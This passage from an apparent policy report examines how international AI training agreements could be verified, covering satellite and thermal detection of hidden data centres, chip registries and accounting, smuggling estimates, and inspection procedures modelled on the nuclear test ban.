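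Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model gave an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

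With a factor-of-two error, a site with an estimated 100 megawatts of IT power could have 60,000 to 240,000 H100-equivalents, even if the monitor knows which chips are inside. Such an estimate is good enough for deciding which sites deserve attention, but far too imprecise for compute accounting.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch had six sources for the total power of each building, including company statements and estimates based on cooling equipment and chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch settled on 147. Test-ban analysts also combine seismic and infrasound records to narrow their estimates. However, a developer hiding a data centre would not announce its capacity, and might file false permits or none. A monitor would therefore lose some of the sources that make Epoch's best estimates reliable.

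### How much of the world's AI computing is on the map

Press coverage of Epoch's project spread a misleading figure. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted a statement on Epoch's website that, in November 2025, "this subset is an estimated 15% of AI compute" delivered by chip manufacturers worldwide. TechSpot then described the 15% as a "hidden subset", made up of facilities too obscure for Epoch to find.

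The 15% figure was the share that Epoch's map covered. Epoch's current page puts the same measure at 46% on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%, and calls it the database's coverage. The increase is consistent with this reading, because the project also grew. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a project that covered 13 of the largest AI data centres in the United States, and by late November 2026 it covered 96 sites, some of them abroad.

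About 85% of the world's AI computing was therefore missing from the map in 2025, and roughly half is missing now. Most of the missing computing is probably not secret. Epoch concentrates on the largest sites, most of them American, and leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. It also acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing capacity. A site's absence from the map therefore gives a monitor only very weak evidence that the site doesn't exist.

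### Construction, heat and electricity records

A large data centre is easiest to notice while it is being built. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years, and that free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites can show land clearing and new buildings. Before the roof goes on, sharper images may show how many rows of computers the building will hold.

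The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* used satellite images to check claims by the developer Khazna about a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame appears to have been nearing completion only in August. The company may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the images still let outsiders compare a public statement about a foreign site with what had been built there.

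Once a data centre is running, ordinary images show little change from month to month, so thermal images could be more useful. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes them as particularly promising for concealed sites because the heat is hard to mask. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings whose temperature barely changes during the day, since AI chips often run around the clock.

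By its announced figures, the Ajman site would release 100 megawatts of heat from 100,000 square metres, or about one kilowatt per square metre. This is about as strong as midday sunshine, so the heat should stand out most clearly at night. A smaller site might be just as warm, but over a smaller area, so it could be harder to tell from the many ordinary buildings with a few warm cooling units on the roof.

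The satellite company SatVu sells thermal images with a resolution of 3.5 metres. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* claims that these images can show when a data centre starts operating, often days or weeks before a public announcement. SatVu has a commercial interest in this claim. The claim is also about known sites, so it doesn't establish that the images could find a secret one. Clouds also block thermal infrared. The Federation of American Scientists lists thermal imagery of data centres as a subject for future research.

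Electricity records are another source of evidence, because a utility has to plan for a new customer that wants 100 megawatts and often has to build a substation. For xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility published the capacity of two substations. A third looked about the same size in satellite images as one with a capacity of 150 megawatts, and the utility later confirmed that it was building a substation to supply another 150 megawatts.

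*Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes monitoring a foreign grid either by obtaining its data through espionage or by measuring its activity with devices. It warns that rough measurements might reveal only large violations. A host government that runs the utility could falsify the records, so a monitor should give more weight to its own measurements.

In the United States, developers normally need air-quality permits for diesel backup generators, and the permits state their number and capacity. Backup capacity often matches the data centre's peak demand, though at the largest AI sites it is increasingly much lower. Public access to permits depends on the local government, and many countries publish less.

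Comparing permits with images led xAI to begin removing gas turbines from its Memphis site. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the company was allowed to install 15 temporary turbines, but photographs from a plane showed 35 in April 2025. xAI began removing the extra ones after public complaints, and an image from October showed 12. However, the site's location and owner were already public, and opponents commissioned the flight specifically to count the turbines.

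### What concealment removes and what it adds

An evader could try to hide some of these signatures by burying the site, placing it next to heavy industry or generating electricity on site. None of these measures would change how much heat the chips produce, and each would create new evidence.

Burying a data centre hides the building, but digging takes time and produces rock that must be disposed of. Anyone digging a cavity for a decoupled nuclear test faces the same problem. Scher and Thiergart note that states already have methods for detecting underground construction, though these may not reveal what the space is for. The heat still has to reach the surface, and warm air or water coming from a place with no known industry would need an explanation.

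Heavy industry can hide a data centre because high electricity use and waste heat look normal there. But a monitor can compare a factory's electricity use with its output, much as economists have used energy data to question China's reported growth. If a steelworks suddenly uses 50 megawatts more and produces no more steel, the extra demand stands out. The comparison works less well for a load of a few megawatts, which may be smaller than the factory's normal variation. Using a factory as cover also makes its managers and workers potential witnesses.

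On-site generation keeps the data centre out of grid records but can increase the site's total heat. If a gas plant turns 40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, supplying 100 megawatts takes 250 megawatts of fuel. The generators release 150 megawatts as heat and the data centre releases the other 100. The plant also burns more than half a million cubic metres of gas a day, which requires a pipeline or constant deliveries. Its exhaust stacks are another sign that analysts can recognise from above.

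Nuclear power does not need regular fuel deliveries, and Scher and Thiergart think some states could covertly use it to supply a site with tens or even hundreds of megawatts. They cite naval reactors, which can produce that much electricity. Few states have such reactors, but in those that do, the absence of a power line or gas pipeline would not be strong evidence that a site has no large computers. The heat from the reactor and the chips would still need an outlet.

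Each form of concealment makes one of the conditions listed earlier easier to meet but adds others. This helps the monitor only if someone is looking for the new traces.

### Could images find a site that someone has hidden?

Researchers disagree about how much satellite images would help. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI computing and data centres, argued in late 2024 that images are of limited use for tracking computing power because they don't readily show how many chips there are, what type they are or how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify construction and give a rough estimate of capacity.

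This reply mostly concerns sites whose location the analyst already knows. The Federation is almost as cautious as the sceptics about finding unknown sites. It warns that even a very large data centre may look too generic to identify, and that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no distinctive equipment outside.

Its analysis focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. But a site drawing 50 megawatts, including cooling, could hold about 50,000 H100-equivalents of current chips. At 40% of peak speed, these would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about six days and California's threshold of 10^26 in about two months. Sites much smaller than 50 megawatts could therefore carry out training runs that an agreement might forbid.

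Epoch's experience supports a middle position. Its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the area and quickly recognised the buildings because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. In these cases, a lead had narrowed the search to a county or a business park, and the owners were not trying to disguise the buildings.

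Software might make a wider search possible. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* suggests using machine learning to search images for AI facilities, as researchers have done in nuclear monitoring. The Federation considers automated detection of data centres still largely conceptual. It would need many example images and a reliable way to distinguish data centres from other industrial buildings. Searching for hidden sites would be even harder, because the examples would all come from sites that nobody had tried to hide.

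Scher and Thiergart prefer to track the chips. They accept that a site with 100,000 H100s would probably be detectable but point out that a developer could split the run among many smaller sites. They believe a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 of them. They also cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide have a capacity above 10 megawatts, many of which could house such a cluster.

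Their second argument is that chips are closer to what the agreement would regulate. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data-centre power went to work other than AI, so inspectors would waste much of their time on irrelevant sites. Some of these sites would run secret government networks, which a state would be reluctant to open. Lastly, making the world's AI chips takes fewer than 20 factories, so a monitor could follow chips from production instead of searching for buildings later.

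This preference applies to a well-funded state that wants to break an agreement. Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring data centres might be enough for less hostile cases, such as domestic regulation. Even against such a state, they would monitor construction as well as chips. If analysts find from records that 50,000 chips may be missing, they can look for places with enough power and cooling to run them. If they see an unexplained building in an image, they can check whether any missing chips could have gone there.

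### Computers abroad and unknown users

A developer that can rent computers in another country does not need a secret building. The monitor may then know the site, its owner and its approximate power, but not who is using the chips.

The National Academy of Sciences considered a similar problem for nuclear tests, in which one country designs a device and explodes it on another's territory. The physical evidence would point to the host. A host that was a party to the treaty and helped with the test would also have broken it. Other states would probably need intelligence or the host's cooperation to identify the country that designed the device.

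Large AI data centres already operate far from many of their potential customers. The fifth-largest on Epoch's list by power is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, with 473 megawatts. Outsiders could locate it and estimate its capacity. But Epoch says it sometimes can't establish who uses a data centre, or how much of it they use, because rental agreements are often secret. It lists Google DeepMind as the user of Google's own site in Omaha, but marks even this as speculative.

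Renting can also leave the host unaware of the activity. A government would almost certainly notice foreigners digging a shaft and bringing in a bomb, but a cloud provider may not know what a customer is training, and the provider's government may know even less. The customer can work from abroad and pay through an intermediary. The customer's country needn't import any chips, so its customs records and electricity use would show no sign of the training.

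Renting computing abroad therefore combines remote-location evasion with masking. If the host country belongs to the agreement, the tools for known data centres still apply, including compute accounting and checks on customers' identities. If the host stays outside the agreement or doesn't supervise its providers, other states would have to rely on informants, intercepted communications and financial records. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes that banks flag unusual purchases of AI hardware. A similar rule could cover large payments for rented computing, though shell companies could make the real customer hard to identify.

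Physical evidence would help less with attribution than it does after a nuclear test, because a data centre's heat contains no information about the customer, whereas radioactive debris can carry information about a bomb's design. The useful evidence is in contracts, account records and network logs, most of which belong to the provider. This evidence may also disappear sooner than the cavity left by an underground test, because the customer can copy the finished model to another country and the provider can give the same chips to someone else the next day.

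An agreement could reduce this problem by making each state responsible for all training on its territory, whoever pays for it. The host would then have a reason to supervise its providers, because it would have to account for an undeclared run even if nobody could identify the customer. The rule would do less to deter the developer's own government, which would have little to fear as long as its role stayed secret.

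## Counting chips to bound what can be hidden

A test ban forbids nuclear explosions, so its monitors look for those. They don't track plutonium or warheads, which a state could stockpile without breaking the ban. Hidden data centres are harder to detect than explosions, so monitors of AI training can't rely on searching alone.

Many proposals for AI agreements therefore also call for counting chips. Every large training run needs advanced chips, whether they are in one building or in hundreds, and only a few companies can make them. If a monitor knows how many chips exist and where nearly all of them are, it can work out how large a hidden run could be without finding it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on such tracking to verify its training limits.

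### The precedent of nuclear safeguards

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. For each plant, the inspectors take the amount present at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with what they measure at the end. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, because that might be enough to make a bomb.

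There is nearly always some difference because nobody can exactly measure the plutonium in a large plant's tanks and pipes. If a plant processes eight tonnes a year and the measurements are off by 1%, the discrepancy is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras and seals, which can show that someone has moved material even when the balance is too imprecise to reveal it.

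Chips are easier to count than plutonium in a tank, because each one is a separate object that can have its own serial number. But missing chips are harder to find. Inspectors can detect plutonium's radiation with portable instruments, whereas a chip in storage gives off nothing. Nuclear inspectors also have a fixed figure for how much material matters, but the number of chips that matters depends on the agreement's threshold and on how long the chips run. This comparison is an inference from how the two kinds of accounting work.

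### The chip balance and its error

The equivalent calculation for chips is

unaccounted for = produced − retired − located

Suppose factories have made 21 million H100-equivalents, owners have retired one million, and the monitor has located 19.8 million. Twenty million should still exist, so the monitor can't locate 200,000 of them, or 1%.

The total in this example is realistic, since figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The 1% is optimistic, because the estimate mentioned earlier from *How to Catch a GPU* leaves about 5% of chips without an identified owner.

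Each number in the balance also has its own error. Suppose the monitor is typically off by 1% for production, 10% for retirements and 0.5% for located chips. If these errors are independent, the typical error in the result is

√(210,000² + 100,000² + 99,000²) ≈ 250,000

The monitor then estimates that 200,000 chips are missing, give or take 250,000, so the number hidden could be anywhere from zero to 450,000. Even a small percentage error in the production estimate is larger than the number of hidden chips the monitor is trying to measure.

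Comparing lists instead of totals would avoid much of this problem. If factories record the serial number of every chip and inspectors record the numbers they find, the monitor can list the missing chips and their last known buyers. The remaining errors come from false entries, chips that never got onto the factory's list, and chips that owners say they have scrapped, which a monitor would want to see.

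### What the missing chips could train

Google's whole site in Omaha has the capacity of roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, that much hardware could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or six times California's threshold. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips, which were slower than H100s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the leading systems had more than 100,000 chips by 2025.

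The first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Epoch projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. The missing chips in the example would therefore be enough to train a model on the scale of the leading models of 2025. They might not be enough for a leading model in 2030, since experts cited by CSIS think each could need millions of chips.

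A monitor can rule out a hidden run by counting alone only if fewer chips are missing than the run needs. The table shows how small the missing share would have to be. The 100 million column uses the world stock that AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected for December 2027.

| Hidden run | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Share of 20 million | Share of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.0016% | 0.0003% |
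| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 0.016% | 0.003% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 0.16% | 0.03% |

A project that ran its chips for a year would need only about a quarter as many. No plausible count could rule out a run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Counting is more useful for limiting the largest hidden runs, since a developer with 200,000 chips can't do the work of two million in the same time.

### What smuggling shows about existing records

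The United States already tries to control where advanced AI chips go. Since 2022, exporters have needed a licence for the most powerful ones, and the government has refused licences for China by default, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips into China anyway. These controls weren't designed to verify a treaty, but the smuggling gives some idea of how easily chips can be kept off the records.

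Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent, which is generally legal.

Epoch based this figure on two estimates. The first started from court cases and press investigations, which describe about 157,000 diverted or missing chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. Epoch lowered this number to account for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raised it to account for undiscovered smuggling, which gave 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales and added an allowance for chips that bypass the market. This gave 700,000.

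The largest unknown is how much smuggling has gone undetected. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of diverted chips have been discovered, but it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. It based the guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a paper from a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed much of its grey-market model from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

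One of Epoch's cases is a chip balance for a single company. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing import records with a physical count can thus direct investigators to a particular company. The gap of about 50,000 doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

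The smuggling estimates don't measure how many chips China could hide from a treaty monitor. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, and many buyers may use them in ordinary data centres that an agreement would require them to declare. But the smugglers mostly wanted to make money, while a state breaking a treaty could use its intelligence services. In *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal*, Buckley and Barnes cite anonymous current and former officials from other countries who say that China's Ministry of State Security has helped companies acquire and smuggle chips for at least two years. China has dismissed a related claim, that the ministry worked with a businesswoman to spy on Nvidia's chief executive, as "pure fabrication".

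### Records, location checks and licences

Sales and customs records are available now and cover chips sold years ago, but they are weak at tracking resale. Under American rules, exporters are supposed to find out who will end up using a chip, though C4ADS identifies gaps in enforcement at the intermediaries. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that new guidance from the Commerce Department lets companies that bought controlled equipment without a licence keep using it until further notice. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that the conditions on newly permitted sales of Nvidia's H200 to China are hard to audit after the sale.

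Procurement records can still reveal small purchases. C4ADS (2026) used Chinese government records to find that universities and research institutions in China had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips cost $1.7 million and were part of much larger contracts. C4ADS needed no access to the buyers, but a government could stop publishing its procurement records if it knew a monitor was reading them.

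A chip registry would track each chip through later sales. As a step towards a registry, CNAS has drafted additions to American export rules that would require companies to notify the government about AI chips. The registry needn't cover ordinary computers. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that an H100 costs about $40,000, and that hundreds of smaller chips are a poor substitute because of delays and limited memory.

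Inspectors could visit data centres to count older chips and add them to the registry. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments granted access. Inspectors would also install cameras to check that the chips stay where they are.

Location checks would reduce the need for visits. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply using a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the time t between message and reply limits the distance d to the chip:

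d ≤ 200,000 km/s × t / 2

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Checks from several servers narrow the area. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be busy, but no chip can reply faster than the signal can travel. The method depends on the secret key staying inside the chip, because anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart say that manufacturers could build location checks into new chips or add a second processor alongside existing ones, but that both probably need better protection against tampering.

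Time-limited licences go further by making a chip stop working unless it receives a new authorisation. Ansari describes a design with thousands of tiny security blocks on each chip, which check the licence and count down an allowance as the chip computes. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years for the new chips to become widespread enough.

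| Tool | Readiness | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and customs records | Available now | Yes, but resales are often missing |
| Chip registry | Needs a legal duty to report | Yes, if owners declare them or inspectors find them |
| Physical counts and cameras | Possible now, with access | Yes, at known sites |
| Location checks | Need better chip security | Only with added hardware |
| Time-limited licences | Years of development | No, unless a secure add-on proves workable |

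Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one such add-on, a secure processor in a tamper-resistant case that controls what the chip may do. They thought engineers could probably design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. But engineers can fit it only to chips the monitor has already found. For chips that disappeared earlier, the monitor has to rely on records, searches and informants. A licence can disable a missing chip only if the manufacturer built the licence in before the chip disappeared.

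States may also refuse to depend on chips that a rival could switch off. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. These methods would be part of national technical means and would still work if China rejected a shared registry.

### What a prepared state could divert

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. A supplement estimates that a competent, secret Chinese effort to keep chips out of the agreement, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The group sees a 20% chance that the true figure is outside this range.

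The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently, and it counts a hidden effort as successful even if the United States strongly suspects it but has no clear proof. The share is of the world's stock when the deal begins, which the scenario puts at about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The interval therefore runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The forecasters' median is 1.5 million, before they allow for the chance of discovery. In one branch of the scenario, they assume a hidden project with about 500,000.

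Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write parts of the Plan A scenario, says in his summary, *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that most chips are in huge data centres that are hard to hide. The two governments would trace the rest using customer records from companies such as Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC. Alexander says this would locate about 98.5% of existing chips, and he treats the other 1.5% as the most that China could hide. Both countries would then move their chips to data centres that the other side could inspect.

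The forecasters had different intuitions while writing the supplement and remain substantially uncertain about their estimate. They have asked for more research on hidden projects, which they think could improve the estimate considerably.

Epoch's smuggling figures allow a rough comparison, though neither Epoch nor the AI Futures Project makes it. If public allegations cover about 300,000 of the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the other 360,000 are about 1.6% of the world's stock, slightly above the 1.4% upper end of the AI Futures Project's interval. American agencies may know about more of these chips than the public does, and a treaty would bring stricter controls. But smugglers had several years and considerable demand, and China would also have both before a deal. The upper end therefore looks low unless governments tighten controls well before an agreement starts.

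Plan A tolerates a small hidden stock of chips because the lawful projects would be so much larger. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would go to AI research and development, 200 times as many as the 500,000 in the hidden project. According to Alexander, the forecasters calculate that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That calculation depends partly on keeping better training methods from reaching the hidden project.

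### Old chips, new factories and false locations

The oldest chips are the hardest to account for, because companies sold them before anyone planned a registry. Inspectors have faced a similar problem with nuclear material. After South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the IAEA used operating records to check how much enriched uranium the country had made. South Africa cooperated because it wanted others to believe it. A state hiding chips might destroy its records, although foreign manufacturers and customs offices would still have copies of some.

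If the world's total computing power grows 2.25-fold a year, as AI 2027 projected, today's chips will provide about 4% of it in four years. Some will break, and a hidden project would have to risk discovery again to replace them. But the chips that still work will be as fast as before, so they could still complete any training run they could complete today.

China's own chip industry is a more serious difficulty. Alexander considers new chips easy to control because so few factories can make them, and Plan A would send inspectors to the factories in both countries. Without that access, Chinese production would have to be estimated from intelligence. If China made a million H100-equivalents a year and the estimate was off by 20%, each year would add an error of 200,000 to the balance, equal to the total number of missing chips in the earlier example.

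Known factories can also supply unknown buyers. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million advanced dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing in AI chips, and stockpiled about a year's supply of memory. A registry that began with finished chips would have missed these parts, so the balance should start when the factory makes the silicon. Tracking sales of advanced memory would provide a second check, since AI chips need memory as well as dies.

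False locations are easier to deal with, because inspectors can visit a random sample of registered chips. By the sampling rule used earlier for declared work, about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of finding a false entry even if only 0.1% of the entries are false. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. IAEA seals work the same way. Neither seals nor sampling helps with chips that never entered the registry, and location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. The Institute for Security and Technology describes remote access through cloud providers as a path of least resistance for buyers who can't import chips.

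A small missing share matters more as chips improve. Counting in H100-equivalents corrects for the new chips' higher speed, and these chips should be easier to track because they come from monitored factories. But a missing share of 1% grows from 200,000 H100-equivalents to a million as the world's stock grows from 20 million to 100 million. If the stock grows 2.25-fold a year, the monitor has to cut the missing share by more than half every year to keep the number of missing H100-equivalents the same, and better training methods would let a developer do more with each of them. The AI Futures Project can accept a constant share because it compares hidden projects with lawful ones that are growing too. A constant share isn't enough for a treaty with a fixed ceiling, because the number of H100-equivalents needed to reach the ceiling doesn't rise with the world's stock.

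## Inspections and informants after a suspicion arises

A gap in a chip registry or an unexplained warm building is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that anyone has trained a forbidden model. Nuclear test monitors have the same difficulty when a seismic signal is too weak to interpret. The test-ban treaty lets them ask the suspected state for an explanation and then, if enough other states agree, send inspectors.

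### An accusation nobody can check

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and using decoupling to hide it. *US accuses China of secret nuclear test* (Hansler and Atwood, 2026) reports that he gave no further details. The Chinese embassy in Washington replied that China keeps to its moratorium on testing. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, said its network had detected nothing that day consistent with a nuclear test.

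However, the network had recorded two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart, according to a statement by Floyd quoted in RIA Novosti's *В ОДВЗЯИ не подтвердили, что Китай испытывал ядерное оружие в 2020 году* (2026). Both were far below about 500 tons, the level at which he said the network can detect nuclear tests. He said nobody could confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

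A weak signal is compatible with the American account. With the best decoupling on record, a 300-ton test would look like an ordinary explosion of about four tons. But small earthquakes and industrial blasts also produce weak signals. An inspection might help settle the question, but the treaty allows inspections only after it enters into force. Until then, other governments have to decide how far to trust American evidence they mostly can't see.

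### From a question to a search

If the treaty were in force, the procedure in its text, which the CTBTO publishes, would work roughly as follows:

1. A state that is worried about an event can ask the suspected state to explain it, either directly or through the Executive Council, a body of 51 member states. The suspected state has 48 hours to reply.
2. If the worry remains, the first state can request an inspection. It must base the request on data from the international network, technical information from its own national technical means, or both.
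3. The CTBTO passes the request to the suspected state within six hours. That state then has 72 hours to explain.
4. The Council votes. At least 30 of its 51 members must approve the inspection.
5. The CTBTO gives at least 24 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. They can search for up to 60 days, but the Council can stop them after reading a progress report, which is due within 25 days of approval.

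The Council can extend the search by up to 70 days or allow drilling, but either decision requires a majority of all its members. It can also suspend a state's right to request inspections as a penalty for an abusive request.

An inspection's search area can't exceed 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a square about 32 kilometres on each side. According to RIA Novosti's coordinates, the two events in 2020 were about 160 kilometres apart, so a single inspection could not have covered both.

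The National Research Council describes a search that gradually narrows. Inspectors first look for promising areas from the ground and the air, and set up seismometers to record aftershocks. They then look for disturbed ground, craters, cracks and buried metal such as the lining of a borehole. Finally, they try to collect radioactive gas or drill for samples. They need to know the location of the explosion to within a few kilometres to find gas, and to within about 100 metres to drill.

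The suspected state can close off sites of up to four square kilometres each, and up to 50 square kilometres in total. The Council's panel thought this might help the inspectors by showing them where to take samples. The centre of a square site of four square kilometres is only a kilometre from the nearest edge, which is close enough for gas sampling and for drilling at an angle.

The panel concluded that an inspection would probably find evidence of a nuclear explosion larger than about 100 tons if the inspectors had a precise location and nobody obstructed them. They would be unlikely to find evidence of much smaller tests. The CTBTO practised a search in 2008 at the former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, but didn't reproduce the timetable of a real inspection.

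Some critics doubt that 30 states would ever vote for an inspection. The panel replied that the possibility of one still deters cheating and gives an innocent state a way to clear its name. The panel also thought that if the United States had enough evidence to request an inspection, it would probably already know whether a test had taken place, so the inspection would mainly help convince other governments.

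### How long the evidence lasts

Inspectors looking for radioactive gas are working against a known clock. The fraction of a radioactive substance that remains after time t is

fraction left = 2^(−t / T)

where T is its half-life. Xenon-133, one of the gases that inspectors would look for, has a half-life of about 5.2 days. After 30 days, only about 2% is left. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from the explosion hit calcium in the rock, has a half-life of about 35 days, so 55% remains after 30 days and 5% after 150.

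The gas also takes time to seep to the surface. Allowing for this, the National Research Council expects inspectors to have a good chance of detecting gas from a one-kiloton test for about 150 days. The United States made its accusation against China more than 2,000 days after the alleged test, so any gas would have decayed by then. A cavity and some longer-lived radioactive material would still be there, but inspectors would have to know where to drill.

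The table gives estimates of how long evidence of a hidden training run would last. They are inferences from the nature of the evidence, because nobody has inspected the site of such a run.

| Evidence | How long it lasts | Who else might have evidence of it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat and power use | Until the chips stop | Satellite companies, electricity companies |
| Logs and saved models | Until the operator deletes or moves them | A cloud provider, if the developer rented the chips |
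| Chips on site | Until someone removes them | Manufacturers, sellers and transport companies |
| Purchase and payment records | Often years | Suppliers, banks and customs offices |
| Building works and power lines | Years | Contractors, owners of old satellite images |
| People's memories | Years | Colleagues, former employees and relatives |

Xenon from a nuclear test decays at a rate no government can change, so inspectors know when they have arrived too late to detect it. An AI developer, however, can delete its logs in minutes, and an inspector who finds none may not be able to tell whether they ever existed. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring operators to keep records and treating missing records as a violation.

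Chips are harder to remove than logs. A typical server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so a site with 5,000 chips has about 80 tonnes of servers. Moving them would take several trucks and many workers, and might attract attention. But the 320 chips needed for a 90-day run at the draft treaty's ceiling weigh about five tonnes with their servers, which one truck could carry. The test-ban timetable could give an evader several days' warning. This would be little help in hiding a cavity hundreds of metres underground, but it could be enough time to empty a small data centre.

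### What a visit could prove

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists what inspectors might check at a data centre. They could compare the chips' serial numbers with the declared inventory, look for signs of tampering, and calculate whether the site's total computing power is within the agreed limit. If the chips keep activity logs, inspectors could also use the logs to check whether the chips ran only approved programs. At the developer's offices, they could read code and training records and interview staff.

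If the agreement required chips to be registered, finding unregistered ones would prove a violation, whatever they had been used for. Inspectors could also use the number of chips to estimate the largest training run the site could have carried out. At 40% of peak speed, 5,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 180 days, three times the EU's threshold. But proof that a forbidden run took place would still have to come from logs, saved models or staff.

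A visit that found nothing would prove little, because the developer might have moved the chips or copied the model elsewhere, or the inspectors might have gone to the wrong building. A seismic signal gives an approximate location, but a gap in a chip registry may identify only the last known buyer. A search area of 1,000 square kilometres could cover a whole city, with thousands of buildings that could hold a small cluster.

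The test ban's rule on closed sites would also work badly for AI, because almost any data centre would fit inside the four square kilometres that a state may close to inspectors. After a nuclear explosion, inspectors at the fence may be able to detect leaking gas. At a data centre, they could measure heat and perhaps the power supply, but they could not read the logs. An AI agreement would need to give inspectors some access to the building.

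Past arms treaties offer little guidance on finding secret sites. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* notes that under the main missile treaties since 1987 between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia, inspectors visited only declared facilities. Governments used satellites and other intelligence to look for undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large AI data centres are. They propose requiring owners to move nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities, so that any sizeable cluster elsewhere would be suspicious in itself. Baker and colleagues suggest also inspecting data centres during construction to check for hidden rooms.

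### Who decides when inspectors go in

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* proposes challenge inspections like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a state that suspects another can call for a visit at short notice. The difficulty is that a state has to make the accusation. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 article from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue that states have tended not to use this right when the suspect has a powerful ally.

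Under one proposal, unusual data would trigger an inspection automatically. A new international organisation would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with any data that companies volunteered. If the data crossed an agreed threshold, inspectors could visit a site without any state making an accusation. States could still request inspections, and inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites.

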